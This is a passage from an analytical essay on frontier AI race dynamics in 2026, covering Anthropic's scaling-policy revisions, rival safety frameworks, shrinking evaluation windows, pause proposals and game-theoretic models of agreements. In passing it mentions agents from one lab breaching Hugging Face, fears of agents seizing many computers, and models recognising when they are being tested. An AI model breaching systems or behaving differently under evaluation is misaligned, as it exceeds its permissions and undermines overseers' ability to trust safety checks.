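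Anthropic relaxed some details too. According to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months because rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it stopped requiring a security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the trustees who help oversee the company gained the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers.

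The most important change for self-improvement was the removal of AI R&D-4, a threshold that a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had dealt with them. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out. It removed the threshold two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic had analyzed Opus 4.6 anyway, in a published report on the model's sabotage risk, but it dropped the requirement when its models were getting close to triggering it.

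Version 3.0 also dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic explains in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

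Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not arisen yet. This means it gave up the pledge because it expected to be outcompeted, not because it had already lost its place by pausing.

The old policy also gave managers a strong reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, even when it had been, because the company would then have to halt. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for the company to be open about this than to maintain a promise it won't follow. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

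People still disagree about how firm the pledge was. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the rewrite, a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. One reader discussing the post quoted an earlier promise to delay development "if needed", and thought it would be strange if that had meant delaying only when rivals did too.

Anthropic gave up a gate on future models because of competition, which is one way a careful developer can lose. It did not weaken the safeguards it already had.

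### How a rival's conduct changes the rules

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an exception much like Anthropic's old one. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards would also have to stay stricter than the rival's.

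This exception matters because the framework includes a blocking gate for self-improvement. If OpenAI's models produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and kept this up for several months, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is vaguer. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, which puts a check inside the self-improvement loop as well as before public release.

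Anthropic's current clauses start with looser rules that become stricter when Anthropic has a clear lead or when all its leading rivals are careful. This reverses the approach of starting with strict rules that can be loosened in response to a careless rival.

| Policy | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
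| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements, but not to the rival's level |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind may not adopt them either |
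| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparably capable model | Anthropic must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Anthropic must delay until it is at least as careful as they are |

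These two duties to delay fit the race models discussed earlier. A leader uses its lead for safety, and a company among careful rivals stays careful too. But neither duty applies in a close race with even one careless rival, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not every rival would be careful. A gate is hardest to keep in such a race, and the present race may well be one. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it has not promised to.

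The policy also has a weaker rule for when a rival develops a better safeguard. Anthropic has to make a significant effort to match the safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost, but it doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime.

### A threshold that stops nothing

Anthropic's duties to delay cover only models that cross its present threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which means two years of progress in one. For the second condition, automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and further acceleration must look likely.

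In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this definition. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes and kept overall progress constant, however large its contribution.

On November 10 the company told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

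Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behavior systematically, and have outside experts review its risk reports. It recommends that the whole industry go further and make a strong argument that such models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

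Anthropic's chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for accepting the risks depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, the board and the trustees must also approve it.

The declaration gives some support to the argument about honesty. Less than nine months after Anthropic removed the threat of a pause, it announced that it had met its most important threshold. It might have been slower to do so if the announcement had meant halting its research.

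### How long outside testers get

Written policies matter less if nobody has time to carry them out. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had days to test models instead of the weeks they used to have. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on its use prevented large experiments.

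Testers also depend on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks the short deadlines and limited access result from this dependence. New York's emissions testing had the same weakness, because a station that failed too many cars lost customers.

Better tests can also be expensive. The testing company EquiStamp was asked for a harder hacking test using unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

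These are testers' own accounts, so they don't show how much testing time has shrunk on average. They also concern checks before public release, not gates on internal use.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive private data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review on November 5, 113 days after July 15. A review like this can show whether a company was honest about its risks, but it comes too late to serve as a gate for the models it covers.

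### The autumn of 2026

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his September essay. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that every company should act as if the breach had been its own.

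Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. According to the essay, even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. But the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for anyone else was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'.

That autumn, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and several prominent safety researchers broke with the company. On November 19, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

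On November 30, Amodei announced several measures in a second essay. They affect different stages of a model's life cycle, though some news reports described them as a single pause.

| What Anthropic announced | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|
| Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture have employee-like access | METR has published findings, with some redactions |
| Pretraining of the next model will start in January at the earliest, not November | None so far |
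| New frontier models will wait 14 days before they do capability research | None so far |
| General release of new frontier models is on hold until filters against misuse improve | Outsiders can see whether models come out, but not why |
| Staff could use one frontier model only in limited ways while testing continued | None so far |
| Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 are following | None so far |

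The pretraining delay got the most attention. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers someone would need to copy it. The work includes building highly restricted computing clusters, cleaning up training data and replacing outside software with the company's own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will last longer if the company isn't satisfied by January.

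Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing six weeks of progress would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it. Lifland's modeling, explained in an earlier section, implies that the company will make up nearly all of it.

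Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a trick. Anthropic is also a listed company, so misleading investors could bring lawsuits. These are good reasons to believe the delay is real, but they are little help in estimating how much research it prevents.

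The 14-day wait will be easier to check, because an embedded evaluator could compare the date a model finished training with the date researchers began using it. The wait applies to each new model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic decides which models those are. It also calls the wait an experiment, so it could end it without breaking a promise.

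Anthropic also assesses its own progress on many of its safety goals. In October it reported that it had finished building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months ahead of schedule. It judged success by comparing the system with the outside hackers it pays to find such flaws (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). That is a sensible test, and a goal with a clear test and a deadline is harder to fudge than a general promise, but Anthropic still assessed the result itself.

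### How others responded

OpenAI has also endorsed slowing down, at least in principle. The AI Daily Brief lists reports from earlier in 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a letter in which more than 1,100 AI workers asked the United States to help pace AI development. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach, which was probably a bigger interruption than Anthropic's 14-day wait, but it was responding to problems it had already found rather than following a standing rule.

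The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged the rest of the industry to accept embedded evaluators too. Amodei sees this as the kind of influence Anthropic hoped to have. It is too soon to say whether rivals will also copy the 14-day wait.

Lifland welcomed the second essay but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, not weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's wider "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic stays at the frontier so that others will copy its good practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that the strategy works to some extent even for a company that is behind. If so, Mowshowitz argues, Anthropic is making the race faster in exchange for standards that are still woefully inadequate.

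### Have the more cautious companies lost?

Anthropic is still at the frontier. In early December 2026 the strongest publicly available models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most, and the AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

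Public models can misrepresent these gaps. When Anthropic holds back a finished model, rivals seem to catch up, even though Anthropic's researchers may be using something better. The public gap matters for sales, but a self-improvement loop depends more on how far apart the developers' internal models are.

Anthropic has not lost commercially either. Its share offering in November raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On the day it announced the delay, its shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45. Investors may have liked the announcement or decided that a six-week delay didn't matter. They may also have been reacting to rumors that weekend, mentioned by Nolan, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company has not confirmed the rumors.

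Anthropic has lost some business by being cautious. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". In October, Amodei listed other sacrifices, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular.

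That list was a reply to a less flattering one by the critic Nathan Calvin, who pointed to deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the abandoned pledge, and a second safety framework with no binding rules on internal use of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei defends the changes to the company's policies as necessary flexibility.

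Anthropic is therefore a debatable example of a careful developer. It has taken some precautions that hurt its business and published more about its risks than most companies would like to, while advancing AI about as fast as anyone. Its record shows that a company can accept some delays and still prosper, but not that it could prosper with a gate that regularly stopped its research.

### Why success is weak evidence

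Anthropic was already a leader when it announced the 14-day wait, its strictest gate, so its earlier success can't show whether companies survive with a gate that strict. Under its old policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause, but it dropped the pledge before keeping it required the company to give up its position. Its record therefore can't show whether it could have kept the pledge and stayed competitive.

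Computing power is probably a larger cause of Anthropic's success. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. More computing power lets a company run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers, and it can also attract researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, after adjusting for living costs.

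An advantage this large could hide how much a very strict gate slows a developer down. By the earlier estimate, research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, so ten times the computing power would make research about three times as fast. A developer with that advantage could stop work for two-thirds of every cycle and still keep pace with its rivals.

Smaller developers can recover part of the difference by training on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI guesses that this is equivalent to having several times as much computing power, but not ten times as much. If it were equivalent to three times as much, the richer company would still do research about 1.8 times as fast, and could spend 45% of its time waiting without falling behind. We can therefore learn very little about how much caution slows a developer down by comparing an American company with a Chinese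 one.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's closest rivals, are better comparisons than MiniMax or Zhipu AI because they have far more computing power. Like Anthropic, both have safety frameworks with competition clauses, and all three companies have kept training and releasing models for most of the past three years. Their gates have been too similar for differences in their results to show how far a developer with a much stricter gate would fall behind.

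Success may also make caution possible. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after raising $81 billion, when it could easily afford to wait. A company that was running out of money, or six months behind its rivals, would have found a six-week delay much harder to accept. If developers take precautions mainly when they are doing well, careful companies will look successful even if every precaution slows them down.

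## Can a careful developer keep its gate without waiting for rivals?

A developer can keep a gate on its own if it can tolerate the delay the gate causes. It can make its checks faster, build a lead and use the extra time for safety work, or accept second place and rely on its example to influence rivals. It can also pause to see whether rivals do the same, or stop for good. Faster checks help regardless of what rivals do. The other options depend on guesses about how rivals would react, and in the autumn of 2026 several well-known writers on AI safety argued about which guesses are right.

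### Cheaper checks

Automation can speed up a check when the slow part is people reading logs. A model that has already passed the gate can read the new model's records, write test cases and try to provoke bad behavior around the clock. But some problems take time to appear. Anna Wang mentions problems involving swarms of agents, long projects or a model's memory, and suggests waiting periods may have to get longer as models improve.

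A developer can also save its strictest checks for the upgrades that matter most. Under Anna Wang's rule, a model would have to wait only if it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the wait by making many small upgrades. Ten upgrades that each speed up research by 2%, for example, together speed it up by 22%, and such gains would add up until an upgrade had to wait. In an emergency, an auditor could let a developer use one checkpoint early, such as when a harmful model was already causing damage and the new one could counter it.

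Exempting small upgrades from the gate does little to speed up progress. If an upgrade would speed up research by 2%, a 14-day non-blocking wait delays progress by only a quarter of a day, according to the earlier formula. The exemption mostly saves testers' time and computing power, which the developer can use to test large upgrades more thoroughly.

Faster testing doesn't help much if a model recognizes the tests, or if nobody yet knows what to test for. A developer that wants to solve those problems before going further needs time for research, and a lead over its rivals can provide it.

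### Spending a lead

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It then plans to pause and use up its lead on alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. After that, it would complete the intelligence explosion and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed, but accepts that it is one of very few complete plans anyone has proposed, and that it might be the best one if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. Amodei describes the company's strategy differently, as we will see.

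The plan is attractive mainly because a late pause may achieve more than an early one. Stronger models can do more of the safety research, and researchers can study something close to the system they are worried about. If AI made safety research 50 times as fast, a 30-day pause would provide about four years' worth. However, some experiments take a month no matter how capable the researcher is. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, similarly argues that even if AI does most of the alignment work, the amount of time it has still matters. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

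CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. Gould and Bostock estimate that Anthropic's present 14-day waits would add 37 days to the path to superintelligence. A developer with a 30-day lead would therefore use it up on routine waits and have no time left for the final pause. This gives a developer that plans to stop near the end a reason to keep its gates less strict until then.

A developer's lead also depends on which rivals pause with it. Suppose its three nearest rivals are 30, 60 and 180 days behind. If it pauses alone, it has 30 days before one catches up. If the nearest rival agrees to pause too, it has 60 days, and if the second also agrees, it has 180. Leading American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, so a careful developer may gain more time by persuading its closest competitors to pause with it than by trying to get further ahead of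 them. It would lose any of these leads if someone stole the model.

**Could rivals see the pause and trust it?** The nearest rivals will probably stop only if they believe the leader has stopped. Carlsmith explains that research on algorithms is harder to monitor than access to computing power. A large training run needs a huge number of chips, but a developer can look for better methods with far fewer. Better methods also let any computing power that escapes the pause achieve more. If the leader halted only its large training runs, rivals could reasonably suspect that its lead was still growing. Evaluators with employee-like access could reassure rivals by checking the smaller experiments too, if rivals trusted the evaluators.

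The leading company might not stop when the plan requires it to, because one more week of research would then bring more progress than any week before it. Its managers would also have to recognize when to stop, using tests that the model might recognize as tests. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. But the company's own leaders would have to reach that conclusion, and they would lose more by it than almost anyone else.

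A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the pretraining delay doubts that Amodei would fake a pause now, because he would lose a lot of trust for a small gain. But the commenter makes an exception for the endgame, when superintelligence is less than a few months away, which is also when the plan requires the company to stop. A record of honest six-week delays is good evidence that a company will keep to the next one, but much weaker evidence that it would give up a decisive advantage.

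Even a well-timed pause may not be enough. If the leader finishes a safe system and a careless rival finishes an unsafe one a month later, the safe system has to be able to contain the unsafe one. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against carelessly built AI, but nobody knows whether it would be good enough.

### The race to the top

Amodei says that Anthropic's strategy is not to build safe AI before others can build the unsafe kind. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market-like forces lead others to adopt them. Amodei expects this to happen in three ways:

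- The company publishes its technical safety methods, and rivals use them.
- Talented people prefer to work for a responsible company, so rivals match its practices to compete for staff.
- The company publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public and governments to oversee the whole industry.

Amodei encourages the hiring effect by asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

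There is some evidence that a careful developer can influence its rivals. According to CA23, which is critical of Anthropic overall, the company has probably led competitors to improve some of their safety practices, and commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, leaders of some of the world's largest AI companies added their support within two days (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). But public support is easy to give, and these leaders may have had their own reasons for giving it.

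Rivals are most likely to copy a practice if the staff and customers it would win them are worth more than what they give up to adopt it. Publishing a safety framework or admitting a few evaluators could easily meet that condition. A gate that used up half of a rival's lead probably would not, because good researchers also like to work for the company with the best models. The race to the top can therefore raise everyone's standards where that takes little sacrifice, without spreading practices that require a large one, such as a strict gate.

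Amodei admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. If rivals move faster because Anthropic showed them what was possible, everyone, including Anthropic, has less time for safety research. The strategy reduces risk overall only if it improves rivals' practices enough to outweigh that lost time, and nobody has measured either effect well. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great if the problem is difficult but within reach of its methods, and much less so if the problem is well beyond them.

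A developer could avoid much of the disadvantage of a strict gate by accepting second place, though its example would then have less influence. A company that trails by a few months could keep a stricter gate, publish its safety research and sell good products without advancing the frontier. It would need enough revenue to stay close, because research on weak models may not apply to strong ones. It would also need the leading company to be willing to use its methods. A careless leader will probably adopt a safety method that also improves its products and ignore one that only slows development.

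Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that a company in Anthropic's position owes the world more than a good example. He is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than your competitors, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. By that standard, a developer can't treat the race as fixed and only try to be more careful than its rivals.

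### The case against stopping alone

The writer Scott Alexander, known for the blog Astral Codex Ten, started the autumn's main dispute with an essay called *Against SURA*. The letters stand for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, which combines three claims about people who take the danger of misaligned AI seriously:

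1. Their companies must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
2. Employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors.
3. Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to race on.

Alexander objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race does continue. He does not oppose pauses in general. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China both pause while existing chatbots keep running, and the opponent keeps attacking a pause by the United States alone.

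In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander divides strategies into Plan A, which works toward a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so Plan C accounts for a large share of the futures that turn out well. Plan C works better if the leading companies take alignment seriously. Telling those companies to stop, and their most worried employees to leave, would ruin Plan C for a slightly better chance at Plan A. Alexander suspects that SURA also hurts Plan A.

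This conclusion assumes that rivals would keep racing if the careful company stopped, and that they would be considerably more dangerous. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the second assumption with an example in which things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful company builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. If the careful company has an even chance of finishing first, stopping alone lowers the overall chance of a good outcome from 70% to 60%.

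If a careful developer's AI were as dangerous as its rivals', stopping would not increase the danger, however ruthless the rivals were. To justify continuing, the developer therefore has to believe that its own AI would be much safer, and it has an incentive to believe this.

### Three replies

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander's strongest point, that the world also needs to prepare for a future without a global pause. But he disagrees about what happens when careful people stop, arguing that advancing AI uses up time everyone needs and that people who leave major companies while raising the alarm change minds. He accepts that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone concerned followed it completely, but says nobody is choosing between everyone leaving and everyone staying. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C, though he admits the effect is unclear.

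His argument depends on the careful developer's actions affecting rivals' speed or governments' attitudes. In the example, if the careful company's departure slowed the race enough to raise the rivals' chance of success from 60% to 70%, stopping would be no worse than racing, even if nobody else stopped. Such a large improvement seems unlikely if the rivals take only a few weeks longer.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more troubled by Plan C itself. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) breaks it into four steps: the careful companies race to widen their lead, agree among themselves to pause at the critical point, concentrate on making one AI as safe as possible, and release it just before the careless companies catch up. Buterin argues that this is functionally the same as an American nationalist's plan to get powerful AI before the bad guys do.

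Buterin appeals to a principle that Alexander used to defend. Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, which favor whoever is right. Racing is symmetric, because a Chinese developer can also believe that it is the responsible one and has to get ahead of dangerous Americans. If every developer follows Plan C, they all race at full speed while planning to stop later, and none of them has much of a lead when the time comes to stop.

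The premise is that rivals think much as we do, and that each side's belief in its own goodness is poor evidence that it is good. This seems right about motives, but conduct can still differ. Some developers test more carefully than others, and evaluators can check which ones do.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees on, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he sees no reason to press the better side to surrender. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons by treaty, but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. He also would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil.

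Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the main problem, which is that the careful company is also building something that could kill everyone. In one alternative Pace offers, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that had stopped the cartels would hardly reward the citizens. A Ukrainian victory would not endanger humanity, so the comparison with Ukraine works only if the careful developer's AI would very probably be safe.

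Häggström doubts that slowing down would be enough. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. The driver has to stop, not just slow to 50. By this analogy, if a developer is close to disaster, it doesn't matter much who its rivals are.

### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of pausing alone. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a conditional pause. One leading developer would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. Its staff would move to alignment research and products rather than lose their jobs. If other developers didn't pause in response, it would resume training.

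The developer would write its own definition of the pause, based on how its teams and projects work. This is much easier than agreeing on a definition with other companies, which can come later. But outsiders will find it harder to judge how much work has stopped.

The main benefit is that the developer loses less if it is wrong about its rivals. To extend the example, suppose that a mutual pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and that a failed conditional pause would cut the careful developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to 40%.

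| What the developer does | Chance of a good outcome if nobody follows | Worthwhile if the chance that others follow is above |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | 70% | – |
| Stops for good | 60% | 29% |
| Stops for good, and the slower race raises rivals' chance of success to 65% | 65% | 17% |
| Pauses, then resumes if nobody follows | 68% | 7% |

These inputs are illustrative, but the ranking doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. A developer would have to be fairly optimistic about its rivals to stop permanently, but it might try a pause it can end even if it is pessimistic about them.

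The option to resume also gives rivals a reason to join the pause. A rival that keeps working gets the whole benefit if the developer stops for good, but if the developer pauses for 60 days, the rival gains at most 60 days and then faces the same competition as before. A shorter pause leaves the rival less to gain by not joining, but it also gives a reluctant board or government less time to change its mind.

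Product work and existing models can support a company for a while. But the best freely downloadable model is only about three months behind, so a company that released nothing better for that long might be charging for something customers could get for free. A pause of a few weeks carries much less of that risk.

The AI Futures Project recommends something similar on a national scale. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. American developers would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Carlsmith sympathizes with restraint but warns that it can backfire by giving ground to authoritarian governments or by provoking a political backlash without making anyone safer. He puts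 particular weight on "building the brakes", meaning having the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence of danger appears. A single developer can do part of this in advance by deciding which projects would stop and where their staff would go.

The hardest part of a conditional pause may be deciding whether it has worked. Irving doubts that a company would always find a conditional pause easier to agree to than an ordinary one, because companies don't usually act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and why. For example, if Anthropic had been pausing when OpenAI halted for two weeks in the summer of 2026, it could have read the halt as a rival following its lead or as a company repairing its own systems, and the two readings would have called for opposite decisions. A developer could make this decision easier by announcing beforehand how long it will wait and what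 it will count as following.

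## Which agreements would stop a gate from being a handicap?

A developer that pauses alone has to guess whether its rivals are pausing too. An agreement can replace that guess with a common rule, someone to check compliance, and a penalty for breaking it. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 range from promises between companies to laws and treaties. They work only if rivals would quickly notice a developer dropping its gate, or if that developer would lose a lot by doing so.

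### When a promise can hold

Suppose two developers decide in each generation whether to keep their gates. Each gets a payoff of *R* = 3 if both keep them and *P* = 1 if both drop them. If only one drops its gate, it gets *T* = 5 and its rival gets less than 1. If they chose only once, each would do better by dropping its gate, whatever the other did.

But the developers choose again in every generation, so each can promise to keep its gate until the other drops its own, and then to drop its gate permanently. Let δ be the weight a developer puts on the next generation relative to the present one.

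- Keeping the gate forever is worth *R*/(1 − δ).
- Dropping it now is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). The threshold here is 0.5, so the promise can hold if the next generation matters to developers at least half as much as this one. It may still fail, because a developer that expects its rival to drop the gate has no reason to keep its own.

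The 0.5 condition is harder to meet in a race that one winner may end than in ordinary business, where companies normally care about next year almost as much as this year. If the race has a chance *h* of ending in any generation, the next generation happens only with probability 1 − *h*, so its weight is multiplied by 1 − *h*. A developer that would otherwise give the next generation a weight of 0.95 can keep its promise only if *h* is at most 47%.

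The prize also makes cheating more attractive. Suppose dropping the gate adds a one-in-five chance of winning a prize worth 20. Then *T* rises from 5 to 9, the required weight rises to 0.75, and *h* can be at most 21%. If everyone knows which generation will be the last, the promise fails completely, because nobody has a reason to keep a gate in that generation. Keeping a gate in the generation before it then earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

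Slow detection has a similar effect. If rivals take *n* generations to notice a breach, the cheater collects *T* in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^*n* ≥ 0.5.

| Generations before rivals notice | Weight needed | Highest chance per generation that the race ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.92 | 3% |

An agreement can keep competitors from dropping the gate if it imposes penalties, but not if it relies on promises alone. If the penalty is certain, anything above 2 makes dropping the gate unprofitable, even in the last generation. If the chance of being caught is only one half, the penalty has to be more than 4. The winner of the race must also be unable to escape it.

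### A legal waiting period

Amodei's proposed legal waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and under the wording Lifland quotes, a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Even 60 days would be long by current standards. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the European Union's code of practice lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

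If a law slows two otherwise identical developers equally, the one behind still reaches each level of capability the same number of days after the leader. The leader's advantage in capability shrinks a little, because the same lead in days produces a smaller gap when growth is slower. If capability doubles every four months, a developer with a 90-day lead is about 1.7 times as capable as its rival. With a 60-day wait for both, it would be about 1.5 times as capable.

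The law would have to cover what companies do internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model is risky because someone might steal it. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public releases unless companies also delay development and internal use. A rule that covered only releases would reduce a careful developer's sales without stopping any developer's self-improvement loop.

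Outsiders can't see which model a company's researchers are using, so enforcement would depend on records, inspectors and employees willing to speak up. Current laws help little. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety frameworks that cover internal use, but the think tank IFP points out that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July breach. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would give companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving internal use.

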